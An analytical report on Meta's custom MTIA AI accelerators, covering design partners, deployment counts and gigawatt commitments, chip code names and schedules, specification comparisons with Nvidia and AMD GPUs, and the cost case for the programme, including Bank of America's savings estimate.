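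Meta appears to be looking for a second design partner for accelerators. In the summer of 2026, 赵's *报道：联发科ASIC拿下谷歌以外“第二大客户”，预计为Meta* relayed a report by the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES that the chip designer MediaTek had secured a second large customer for custom chips besides Google. People in the industry widely expected the customer to be Meta. Supply-chain sources said the two companies were working mainly on an AI accelerator and that Meta's agreement with Broadcom had not interrupted the project.

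On 13 July, Liu (2026) went a little further in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, citing industry sources who described MediaTek as a clear partner of Meta and expected Broadcom to remain a key partner too. Both accounts rely on DIGITIMES and its unnamed sources, so they do not confirm each other. Neither makes clear whether MediaTek is working on a future MTIA generation or a separate chip.

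MediaTek would be a credible alternative to Broadcom because it already works with Google on TPUs, with production planned until 2028 or 2029. It would be most useful to Meta for chips whose design has not started. With MTIA 450 in testing and MTIA 500 close to completion in September 2026, MediaTek could do little to help with either if Broadcom ran into trouble. Being able to give a later generation to MediaTek should still help Meta negotiate with Broadcom.

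Meta's work with Qualcomm and Arm does less to spread this risk. Constantin (2026), in *Qualcomm lands Meta as first named customer*, reported in June that Meta would use Qualcomm's new Dragonfly C1000 data-centre chip. The Next Web mentions custom processors that Meta designed with Arm. According to 赵, both partnerships are for CPUs. These chips could work alongside MTIA but could not replace it.

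GPUs are a better safeguard. According to The Next Web, Meta has commitments for six gigawatts of AMD GPUs and millions of Nvidia chips, and rents capacity from the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius. Meta's software can run the same PyTorch models on GPUs and MTIA, so the company could move much of its work to GPUs if a Broadcom design came late, though it would lose the savings it wanted from MTIA.

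Working with several partners also makes it harder to reuse chiplets from one generation to the next, because each additional partner brings its own blocks, design methods and schedule. An industry observer quoted by 赵 thought Meta's approach to AI chips looked scattered, with repeated changes to its own designs and several different CPU partners.

These arrangements do little to reduce Meta's dependence on TSMC, which also makes the GPUs. MediaTek, like Broadcom, has no advanced factories and relies on TSMC for such chips.

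## How many MTIA chips are in use, and how many are promised?

Meta had hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in use by March 2026, probably nearly all of them MTIA 200. It has not published an exact count. In September 2026 Meta said it had committed to deploying more than one gigawatt of its own chips over the next twelve months. One gigawatt could mean about 350,000 to 420,000 of the new, much larger chips, and would be about 7% of the 14 gigawatts of computing Meta plans to have in 2027.

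### The chips in use

The best official figure comes from Meta's March 2026 announcement: "We deploy hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips for inference workloads". These chips serve both ads and ordinary posts. Tom's Hardware took the figure to mean chips already deployed, which is the natural reading, although it could also include some that Meta was still installing.

The chips in Meta's count must be almost entirely MTIA 200. The count is of chips used "for inference", so it presumably excludes MTIA 300, which trains recommendation models. MTIA 400, 450 and 500 were still to come. Of the two oldest chips, MTIA 100 and MTIA 200, Meta's engineers have called the first experimental.

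"Hundreds of thousands" could mean from 200,000 to nearly a million. If Meta has 300,000 MTIA 200 chips, they fill 12,500 servers in about 4,200 racks. Those racks would average about 260 per region if spread evenly over the 16 data-centre regions where Meta first put the chip into production. A server with 24 of these chips does about as much recommendation work as one with eight GPUs, so 300,000 chips would do the work of about 100,000 GPUs. If Meta has 900,000 chips, all these figures triple.

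The number of MTIA 300 chips is harder to estimate because Meta has not said how many it owns. In March Meta described the chip as "already in production", which can mean either that a factory is making it in volume or that it is doing live work. Both are probably true, since Meta has published results from a production model trained on 40 of the chips. But Meta may run many such jobs at once, so the total could be higher.

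### Iris, Arke and Astrid

In July 2026 Reuters reported on an internal Meta memo about a chip code-named Iris. Reuters said Meta planned to start manufacturing the chip in September and had unveiled it in March under its technical name, but did not say which of the four chips announced that month it was.

Iris is almost certainly MTIA 400. Bloomberg's September reporting, relayed by Gestión and 杨, identifies Arke as MTIA 450 and Astrid as MTIA 500. That leaves MTIA 300 and MTIA 400 as candidates for Iris, and MTIA 300 was already in production in March. *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips* also matches Iris with MTIA 400. Curry (2026), in *Meta’s Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting*, calls Iris Meta's fourth custom chip, which fits if MTIA 100, 200 and 300 were the first three.

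The technology site Wccftech, citing DIGITIMES, wrote that Meta had intended to mass-produce Iris by the end of 2025 and follow it with Olympus, which it later cancelled. Arke was not in the original plan. If this is right, Iris is at least eight months late. But DIGITIMES or its sources may have confused Iris with MTIA 300, which was in production by March 2026. Reuters's dates for Iris deserve more weight because it saw Meta's memo.

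### The March schedule and later reports

The table compares Meta's position in March with the latest reports on each chip.

| Chip | Code name | Position in March 2026 | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | not reported | In production | Training recommendation models |
| MTIA 400 | Iris | Laboratory tests finished | Manufacture planned from September 2026 |
| MTIA 450 | Arke | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 | First 12 samples received on 1 September 2026; deployment in the first half of 2027 |
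| MTIA 500 | Astrid | Deployment planned for 2027 | Design to be finished around October 2026; deployment by the end of 2027 |

Meta's public schedule has not clearly slipped. Bloomberg Law reported in March that Meta planned to deploy all four generations by the end of 2027, and the latest date for MTIA 500 just meets that goal. *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips* gave mid-2027 for MTIA 500, but Meta's own plan was less specific. The target for MTIA 450 has loosened from "early 2027" to "the first half of 2027", so the chip could arrive a few months later than Meta first intended and still be on time.

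According to the July memo, testing of MTIA 400 took only six weeks and found no major problems. Reuters saw this as a sign of momentum in a programme that had "floundered" since it began more than half a decade earlier. But Meta had already reported in March that it had finished testing MTIA 400 in the laboratory. The memo may describe those same tests, in which case the planned start of manufacture came about half a year after testing ended. Or Meta may have tested the chip again, perhaps after making changes.

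If TSMC started making the chips in September, they would probably reach Meta's data centres around the end of the year or later. A wafer typically spends about three months in an advanced factory, and the chips then need packaging and more tests before Meta can install them. Curry wrote that Meta hoped to have Iris installed by September, which is hard to reconcile with the memo unless Curry meant a small number of early chips.

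It is unclear whether manufacturing began on time. Meta declined to comment on the memo, and Yee Jiun Song's remarks relayed by 杨 in mid-September were about the two later chips. No later report appears to confirm that TSMC has started making MTIA 400 in volume.

MTIA 450 was still at the sample stage in September, and Song said that TSMC was increasing its output. He expected Meta to deploy MTIA 500 more widely than MTIA 450.

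A shortage of memory could delay all three chips. According to the memo, Meta has signed long-term supply agreements with Samsung for memory chips, Sandisk for flash storage and Sumitomo Electric for fibre-optic equipment. Reuters noted that such agreements have become critical because memory is scarce and prices have risen sharply. MTIA chips will need a lot of memory; 360,000 MTIA 450 chips would contain over 100 million gigabytes of HBM. It is not known whether the Samsung agreement covers HBM for MTIA.

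### How many chips a gigawatt can power

Meta gives its plans for the new chips in gigawatts of electrical power. 杨 reports that the company's commitments for the 12 months from September 2026 exceeded one gigawatt. Song expected faster growth after that unless the AI market or demand for AI collapsed. The gigawatt 杨 reports is probably the same one that Meta promised in its April agreement with Broadcom, so the two should not be added together.

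To estimate how many chips a gigawatt can power, we have to estimate how much of that power reaches them. Suppose a rack holds 72 MTIA 450 chips, which draw up to 1,400 watts each, or 101 kilowatts in total. Its CPUs, switches and other parts draw another 50 kilowatts, and cooling and electrical losses in the building add 20% to the total. The rack then takes about 181 kilowatts, of which 56% goes to the MTIA chips. If the data centre also keeps some power in reserve, half is a reasonable round figure for the chips' share.

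Half a gigawatt would be enough for the following numbers of chips:

| Chip | Thermal design power | Chips per 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 800 W | 625,000 |
| MTIA 400 | 1,200 W | 417,000 |
| MTIA 450 | 1,400 W | 357,000 |
| MTIA 500 | 1,700 W | 294,000 |

Meta does not expect to deploy MTIA 500 until late 2027, after the 12 months are over, so the first gigawatt will probably consist mainly of MTIA 400 and 450 chips, or roughly 357,000 to 417,000 chips in total. The total could be higher if Meta also counts new MTIA 300 chips towards the gigawatt.

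These estimates depend heavily on what Meta means by a gigawatt. If it counts only the power of the accelerators, one gigawatt would be enough for 714,000 MTIA 450 chips, twice as many as in the table. Chips also often draw less than their thermal design power, which is an upper limit. Meta cut the power budget for its MTIA 200 racks by nearly 40% after it saw how much they used in production. A similar cut for the new racks would let Meta run as many as two-thirds more chips on the same power, though racks running busy language models may have less unused power to cut.

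Installing 357,000 chips in a year would be a big task, requiring Meta to install about 30,000 chips, or 410 full racks, every month. If large deliveries start only in January 2027, Meta will have about eight months left and will need to install about 45,000 chips a month.

### Why chip counts and gigawatts don't match

Meta already has several hundred thousand MTIA chips, and another 357,000 might only double the total. But the commitment is larger than that count suggests because an MTIA 450 is a far larger product than an MTIA 200, as a comparison of two hypothetical fleets shows.

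| | 300,000 MTIA 200 | 357,000 MTIA 450 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 300,000 | 357,000 | 1.2 times |
| Power of the accelerators | 26 MW | 500 MW | 20 times |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 53,000 PFLOPS | 1.25 million PFLOPS | 24 times |
| Main memory bandwidth | 61,000 TB/s | 6.6 million TB/s | 107 times |

The power figure for the older fleet is 300,000 chips times 85 watts each. The bandwidth comparison overstates the practical difference because MTIA 200 gets much of its data from SRAM instead of main memory. The new fleet would still draw about 20 times as much power and do arithmetic about 20 times as fast as the old one, with only 19% more chips.

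Gigawatts are a better guide to the size of a data centre, but they don't measure computing capacity either. Per watt, MTIA 400 and MTIA 450 have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but MTIA 450 has 71% more memory bandwidth. A gigawatt of MTIA 450 could therefore generate many more answers than a gigawatt of MTIA 400, though it would process long prompts at about the same speed.

### Purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Google

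Meta also made very large commitments to other companies' chips in 2026.

| Supplier | Reported commitment |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Millions of GPUs |
| AMD | Six gigawatts of GPUs, worth up to $100 billion |
| Google | TPU accelerators, in a multibillion-dollar deal |
| Meta's own MTIA | More than one gigawatt in the 12 months from September 2026 |

The AMD agreement alone is for up to six times as much power as Meta's first commitment to its own chips, but it is a long-term agreement and may take several years to fulfil. Tom's Hardware and Curry put its value at $100 billion or up to that amount. Tech Brew listed a $60 billion deal from the same few weeks, presumably a lower estimate for the AMD agreement. Over six gigawatts, these figures come to about $17 billion and $10 billion per gigawatt.

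The Nvidia commitment is harder to compare because it was reported as a number of chips rather than in gigawatts. If it covers two million GPUs that each draw 1,400 watts, as MTIA 450 does, the GPUs alone would draw 2.8 gigawatts. The data centres would need 5.6 gigawatts if half of their power reached the GPUs. Nvidia's share of Meta's computing would then also be several times MTIA's, at least until Meta goes beyond its first gigawatt of MTIA chips.

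All this is part of a rapid rise in Meta's spending. In October, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. In July, Meta (2026) had given a range of $130 billion to $145 billion, including repayments on finance leases, a way of paying for equipment or buildings over time. Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Analysts expected about $140 billion for the full year, almost double the 2025 figure.

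Meta's budget covers much more than accelerators, and the company does not say how much of it goes to MTIA. The spending has used up the cash Meta's business generates. Gerut reports that free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Meta therefore has less room than before to pay for delays or for chips it turns out not to need, though it will not necessarily cut its chip orders.

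### MTIA's share of Meta's computing

According to the July memo, Meta planned to deploy seven gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026 and to double that number in 2027. This could mean installing another 14 gigawatts in 2027 or reaching a total of 14. Reuters seems to have read it as a total, since its story begins with a plan to raise Meta's "overall computing power" to 14 gigawatts.

The cost of GPUs also suggests that 14 gigawatts is a total. At $10 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt, 14 gigawatts of new GPUs would cost between $140 billion and $233 billion. Meta's capital budget for 2026 is no more than $145 billion, which also has to cover buildings, networks and power equipment. But Meta rents some of its capacity, and its own chips may be cheaper than GPUs, so the larger figure is not impossible.

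The MTIA 200 chips in use draw very little of Meta's power. If Meta has 300,000 of them and half of the data centres' power reaches the accelerators, they need about 51 megawatts in total, or 0.7% of seven gigawatts. Even 900,000 chips would need about 2%.

MTIA 300 could substantially raise MTIA's share of the seven gigawatts, because each chip draws more than nine times as much power as an MTIA 200. Another 400,000 of them would bring the share to about 10%. Meta has published nothing to suggest that it has anywhere near that many, but it has not ruled that out.

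The new gigawatt would be about 7% of a 14-gigawatt total. If Meta instead adds 14 gigawatts to the seven it planned for 2026, the share would be less than 5%. Either share would be higher if Meta far exceeded its commitment or expanded quickly in late 2027. Meta and Broadcom have spoken of several gigawatts in all but have not published dates for the later phases.

These are shares of electrical power, and MTIA's share of the useful work may differ. Power is a fairly good guide to useful work for recommendation inference, because MTIA 200 did about as much work per watt as GPUs on the nine models for which Meta published results. It is less reliable for generative AI, because Meta has not published comparable results for the new chips.

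MTIA may handle a much larger share of some kinds of work. Recommendation inference, which chooses posts and ads, needs far less power than training large generative models, so MTIA could account for a small share of Meta's total power but a large share of the power used for recommendations. The company's description of MTIA as "at the center of our AI infrastructure strategy" fits recommendations better than it fits Meta's computing as a whole.

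Andromeda, the advertising system that handles the retrieval stage of the ad funnel, shows why that share is hard to determine. It ran on both Nvidia chips and MTIA when Meta introduced it in December 2024, and Rijo writes that Meta had extended it to AMD chips by January 2026. Meta has confirmed that Andromeda uses MTIA but has not said how it divides the work among the chips.

Even less is known about the models that make the final choice of ads. Meta transfers knowledge from its large advertising model, GEM, to hundreds of smaller models that serve live traffic. According to Rijo, Meta has not disclosed which chips run each of these smaller models, so outsiders cannot tell what share of its ad decisions depends on MTIA.

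## Do the new chips compare well with the GPUs that Meta could buy?

MTIA 400 has slightly better specifications than most of the Nvidia and AMD GPUs that were on sale when Meta announced it in March 2026. MTIA 450 has more than twice those GPUs' memory bandwidth, as Meta claimed. But Meta will deploy MTIA 450 in 2027, when Nvidia and AMD should be selling GPUs with slightly more bandwidth and far faster 4-bit arithmetic, so the chip's advantage will have to be lower cost. Bank of America estimates that Meta could save $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips. Meta has not published the prices or test results that would let outsiders check this.

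### What Meta means by "leading commercial products"

In March 2026 Meta called MTIA 400's performance "competitive with leading commercial products" and MTIA 450's HBM bandwidth "much higher than that of existing leading commercial products". It named no product in either case, but "existing" suggests that it meant chips already on sale. The leading ones were Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and the later B300 (Blackwell Ultra), and AMD's MI350 series.

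The table compares Meta's three newest chips with these GPUs and their successors. It also includes Ironwood, a 2025 version of Google's TPU designed for inference. The memory figures for the B200 and AMD's MI355X come from *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and AMD. Ironwood's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware. The rest are the manufacturers' specifications, except for Rubin's power, which is a range from press reports. A dash marks a figure that is missing or too uncertain to use.

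| Chip | On sale or in use | HBM | HBM bandwidth | 4-bit PFLOPS | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 9 | 1,000 W |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 15 | 1,400 W |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 10 | 1,400 W |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | none | — |
| **MTIA 400** | Around the end of 2026 | 288 GB | 9.2 TB/s | 12 | 1,200 W |
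| Nvidia Rubin | Planned for late 2026 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 50 | 1,800 to 2,300 W |
| AMD MI455X | Planned for late 2026 | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s | 40 | — |
| **MTIA 450** | First half of 2027 | 288 GB | 18.4 TB/s | 21 | 1,400 W |
| **MTIA 500** | Late 2027 | 384 to 512 GB | 27.6 TB/s | 30 | 1,700 W |

Meta's description of MTIA 400 as "competitive" is fair if it meant the GPUs of 2025. The chip has 15% more memory bandwidth than any of them and as much memory as the largest. Its 16-bit arithmetic is a third faster than the B200's, and its links to other chips in the rack carry 1.2 TB/s each way, compared with the B200's 0.9. XPU.pub likewise concluded that the chip exceeds Blackwell in bandwidth, 8-bit speed and 4-bit speed. The 4-bit comparison holds only for the original Blackwell, because the B300 is 25% faster than MTIA 400 at 4-bit arithmetic.

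The claim about MTIA 450 was also correct in March, since the chip's 18.4 TB/s of bandwidth is 2.3 times that of the Blackwell and MI350 GPUs. But the claim compared a chip due in 2027 with products from 2024 and 2025.

### The GPUs of 2027

Rubin has 20% more memory bandwidth than MTIA 450 and 2.4 times its 4-bit speed. How these differences affect a language model's speed depends on the stage. The table below uses the earlier example of a model with 100 billion 4-bit parameters and assumes that each chip reaches its peak speed.

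| | B300 | MTIA 450 | Rubin | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights for one new token | 6.3 ms | 2.7 ms | 2.3 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Processing a 100,000-token prompt | 1.3 s | 0.95 s | 0.40 s | 0.67 s |

MTIA 450 would generate answers almost as fast as Rubin but take more than twice as long to process a long prompt. Its lower power draw makes up for some of this. If Rubin draws between 1,800 and 2,300 watts, MTIA 450 has 7 to 37% more bandwidth per watt than Rubin. Rubin would still do at least 45% more 4-bit arithmetic per watt.

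In September 2026, Meta vice president Yee Jiun Song also compared Meta's chips with Nvidia's current products. According to 杨, Song said Meta's chips run AI models more efficiently because Meta does so much of the engineering itself. Song also said Meta expected to keep building chips that could compete with its suppliers' products over the next few years.

MTIA 500 should have about 25% more bandwidth than Rubin. But Nvidia plans to release a larger version, Rubin Ultra, in the second half of 2027, when Meta expects to deploy MTIA 500. Frequent releases may keep Meta's chips close to the best GPUs in bandwidth without giving them a lasting lead.

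### From specifications to cost

Two chips with the same specifications can run the same model at very different speeds. Zhang and colleagues compared the B200 with AMD's air-cooled MI350X, which has the same bandwidth and almost the same 16-bit speed. After engineers moved Meta's recommendation models to the MI350X, tuning the models for that chip made training up to 1.5 times as fast.

They got it by rewriting kernels and changing the models to use the AMD chip's larger memory. Afterwards, the MI350X trained a representative set of models at 101% of the B200's speed on average. MTIA 450 will need similar work, and even extensive tuning may not bring it as close to its peak.

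A comparison based on the specification sheet would also overstate how much electricity Meta's B200s use. The B200 normally has a limit of 1,000 watts, but Meta runs it at 750 so that it can cool the servers with air.

Meta probably also pays Broadcom a lower margin on its own chips than it would pay Nvidia on GPUs. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, so a GPU that cost $10,000 to make might sell for around $40,000. Duprey reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says custom chips outperform GPUs at half the cost. Tan's company sells such chips, and "half the cost" may leave out what the customer spends on design and software.

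If an MTIA 450 cost 40% less than a Rubin GPU, Meta would pay 28% less for each unit of memory bandwidth but 43% more for each unit of 4-bit speed. The MTIA 450 would then be good value for generating answers but poor value for processing prompts. Meta could avoid this problem by running the two stages on different chips.

### How many chips pay for a design

Whether a cheaper chip saves Meta money depends on how much work each chip does and how many Meta installs. The figures in this example are invented.

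A GPU costs $50,000 over its life, including electricity and its share of the server. An MTIA chip costs $30,000 but does only 80% as much work. That work would have cost $40,000 on GPUs, so each MTIA chip saves $10,000. If design and software cost $1.5 billion, Meta breaks even at 150,000 chips.

As a formula, the break-even number is *F* / (*r* × *G* − *M*). *F* is the fixed cost, *G* and *M* are the lifetime costs of a GPU and an MTIA chip, and *r* is the work an MTIA chip does compared with a GPU. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

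| Change | Saving per MTIA chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 150,000 |
| Design and software cost twice as much | $10,000 | 300,000 |
| Memory prices add $4,000 to both chips | $9,200 | 163,000 |
| Poor software cuts MTIA's work from 80% to 65% of a GPU's | $2,500 | 600,000 |
| The lifetime cost of a GPU falls by 20% | $2,000 | 750,000 |
| A new GPU does a third more work for the same money | none | never breaks even |

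A gigawatt of data-centre power might be enough for about 357,000 MTIA 450 chips. In this example, that volume would pay for the design even if the design cost twice as much as planned, but not if the software were poor or GPUs became 20% cheaper. Buying in volume doesn't help if the chip falls too far behind GPUs.

### Bank of America's $8.5 billion

Bank of America estimated that MTIA could save Meta roughly $8.5 billion in 2027. Duprey, who reported the estimate in September 2026, does not name the analyst. It was probably Justin Post, whom Benzinga's *Meta's Stock Surges on Hidden AI Cost Breakthrough* names as the author of the bank's July note on Meta.

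The bank assumed that Meta would deploy five to six gigawatts of its own capacity in 2027 for about $200 billion, that chips would account for 60% of this cost, and that MTIA would be about 40% cheaper than other companies' chips. Multiplying these figures gives $48 billion, not the $8.5 billion that Duprey says it gives. The chips would cost $120 billion, and Meta would save 40% of that if every chip were an MTIA.

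The estimate makes sense if MTIA accounts for about 18% of the chip spending it would replace, or roughly one gigawatt out of 5.5. That is close to Meta's commitment for the 12 months from September 2026, so the bank very likely used a similar figure. Even then, $8.5 billion is only about 4% of the $200 billion.

The assumed cost per gigawatt is also uncertain. In July Post estimated it at about $22 billion, half his earlier estimate of $45 billion. He divided a budget of about $145 billion by 6.5 gigawatts, of which 5.5 were due in the second half of 2026. He relied on the Reuters story about Meta's internal memo, in which Reuters later corrected a figure from 5.5 gigawatts to 2.5. If Post used the uncorrected figure, his total falls to 3.5 gigawatts and the cost rises to about $41 billion per gigawatt. The September assumptions imply $33 billion to $40 billion, so the bank seems to have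 dropped the $22 billion estimate.

A bigger problem is that the calculation treats a gigawatt of MTIA as equal to a gigawatt of GPUs. At the bank's prices, a gigawatt of GPU capacity costs about $36.4 billion, including $21.8 billion for the chips. MTIA would reduce the total by $8.7 billion, to $27.6 billion. But if MTIA did only 80% as much work with the same power, Meta could do that work with 0.8 gigawatts of GPUs for $29.1 billion, and the saving would shrink to $1.5 billion. Below 76%, MTIA would cost more than GPUs for the same work, because Meta would have to pay for extra buildings, cooling and networks.

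MTIA 450 should easily exceed that threshold when memory bandwidth is the limit, but its specifications imply less than 70% of Rubin's speed per watt when 4-bit arithmetic is the limit. The $8.5 billion is therefore a reasonable guess for a gigawatt of chips used mostly to generate answers, but too high for chips that process long prompts much of the time. The figure also depends on Meta installing the chips on schedule.

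### Cancelled and redesigned chips since 2024

The most serious setback was the cancellation of Olympus, which Meta had already delayed. A second-hand summary, TBPN Digest's *Meta expands AI chip roadmap with new ARC project on TSMC 2nm* (2025), says that Meta moved Olympus from late 2027 to the first half of 2028 so it could redesign the chip to compete with Rubin.

The same summary describes a new chip called ARC, for inference and the later stages of training, with mass production planned for the first half of 2027. ARC's timing and name resemble those of MTIA 450, which is code-named Arke. But TBPN Digest expected MediaTek to win the design work, and Meta developed MTIA 450 with Broadcom, so the two chips may be separate projects.

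After the cancellation became public in February 2026, *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that Meta was switching to a simpler version. Meta placed a very large order with Nvidia the same month, and SiliconANGLE (2026) asked whether this was bad news for Meta's own chips. *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip* (Molla) reports that Broadcom's Tan responded to these doubts on a conference call, assuring investors that the relationship with Meta was getting stronger.

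Meta then appears to have stopped another project. In June, *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung* (Farooqui, 2026) relayed Korean reports that Samsung's chip-design division had suspended work on a custom chip at Meta's request. The reports gave no reason and did not link the chip to MTIA.

Meta's purchase of the start-up Rivos has also gone badly so far. Ma and colleagues report that Meta has since laid off about 30% of the engineers who came with the company. One benefit of the deal was that Meta could manage the manufacture and testing of its chips without a partner such as Broadcom. Ma and colleagues estimate that Meta could have built a team to do this for perhaps $100 million a year or more. At $100 million a year, the $2.5 billion Meta paid for Rivos would have funded that team for 25 years.

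Most of these failures involved chips meant to do something new. The four chips Meta announced in March develop its existing architecture step by step, and Meta has not cancelled any of them. The record therefore gives more reason to doubt Meta's plans for a training chip than to doubt MTIA 450 and 500.

### The case for and against the programme

**Meta knows its workload.** It writes its own models, runs them in its own apps and can tell its chip designers what models are coming. 杨 reports that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its most advanced models, is helping to tune the inference chips for future ones. The 44% saving on MTIA 200 is the best evidence that designing chips for its own workload can work.

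But Meta still made an expensive mistake with GPUs, despite knowing its workload. It ordered Ariel, a special version of Nvidia's GB200 system with one GPU per CPU instead of two. The extra CPUs and their memory suited recommendation models. Ma and colleagues calculate that Ariel's total cost of ownership was 14% higher than the standard system's. They say that all of Meta's GB200 systems were Ariel, which left its language-model teams with worse hardware than competitors had. Meta bought the standard configuration for the next generation.

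Meta avoided that mistake with MTIA 450 and 500 by designing them for language models, but the chips could still be poorly suited to the language models of 2028.

**GPU makers now adapt their products too.** AMD has confirmed that it is making a custom GPU for Meta. It will have 144 GB of memory, a third as much as the standard chip, according to *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026). Ma and colleagues add that it has half the computing silicon and half as many memory stacks, each with eight layers instead of twelve, which also works out to a third of the memory.

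Meta wants this GPU for recommendation models, so it can now buy some of the specialisation that used to require designing its own chip. Ma and colleagues think the design is a mistake, because Meta's language-model researchers will prefer Rubin. The price Meta pays still has to include a profit for AMD, and Meta controls less of the design than it does with MTIA.

**GPUs improve every year.** The break-even example shows how quickly a better GPU can wipe out the savings. Meta's response is to release a chip every six months and to compete on cost per answer instead of top speed. This is sensible as long as memory bandwidth remains the bottleneck and MTIA's bandwidth stays close to that of GPUs. Meta has less protection against a fall in GPU prices, and Nvidia's margin is high enough that it could cut prices substantially and still make money.

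Meta would also benefit from such a cut. If it were buying two million GPUs at $35,000 each, a 3% discount would save $2.1 billion, more than the design cost in the invented example. Duprey quotes Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, as saying that custom chips provide "long term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage".

It is hard to say how much of that leverage comes from MTIA, because Meta's use of AMD chips already provides some. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta uses hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference and trains models on tens of thousands more. Models that can run on AMD chips make up over 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by the resources they use. MTIA probably adds most to Meta's bargaining power in work where it is already proven, such as recommendation inference.

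**Adopting any new accelerator is difficult.** The internal memo about time lost on the latest GPUs also described deploying them as costly, according to Pakistan Today's *Meta to begin production of in-house AI chip in September* (2026). Critics can reasonably ask why Meta's own chips would be easier to adopt, when Nvidia's software is more mature and many other customers find its bugs.

MTIA 400 is likely to be at least as hard to deploy as a new GPU, because it is Meta's first chip in a 72-accelerator rack. Meta can argue that MTIA 450 and 500 will be easier, because they will go into a rack it already uses and it controls the firmware, the racks and the timing.

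**Memory has become scarce and expensive.** Unlike MTIA 200, the new chips need as much HBM as GPUs do, and an MTIA 450 has the same capacity as a Rubin GPU. In the break-even example, higher memory prices hardly matter because they raise the cost of both chips. A shortage could do more damage than higher prices, because the new chips are useless without HBM and manufacturers may give priority to Nvidia, which buys far more of it than Meta does.

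**In-house chips have worked elsewhere.** XPU.pub compares Meta with Google, which has successfully deployed seven generations of TPUs. Amazon and Microsoft have also built inference chips, and Tom's Hardware concludes that the large cloud companies no longer think GPUs are worth the premium for inference. But Google has been making TPUs for more than a decade and can also rent them to outside customers.

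XPU.pub was more sceptical about Meta's record. It wrote in March that MTIA's limited deployment had so far made it look like "a vanity project", though it thought Meta would be among the leading suppliers if it carried out the new plan. "Vanity project" seems too harsh for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips in use, but it is closer to the truth for generative AI, where Meta has not yet published results from MTIA in large-scale use.

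Tech Brew's *Meta's chip shot* (2026) quotes Gartner analyst Gaurav Gupta as saying that Meta's chips challenge Nvidia "to some extent" but that demand is growing fast enough for everyone. This growth also makes the programme less risky for Meta. Even if MTIA 450 turns out slower than planned, Meta may still need every accelerator it can get, so having the chip can be more useful than waiting for a better GPU.
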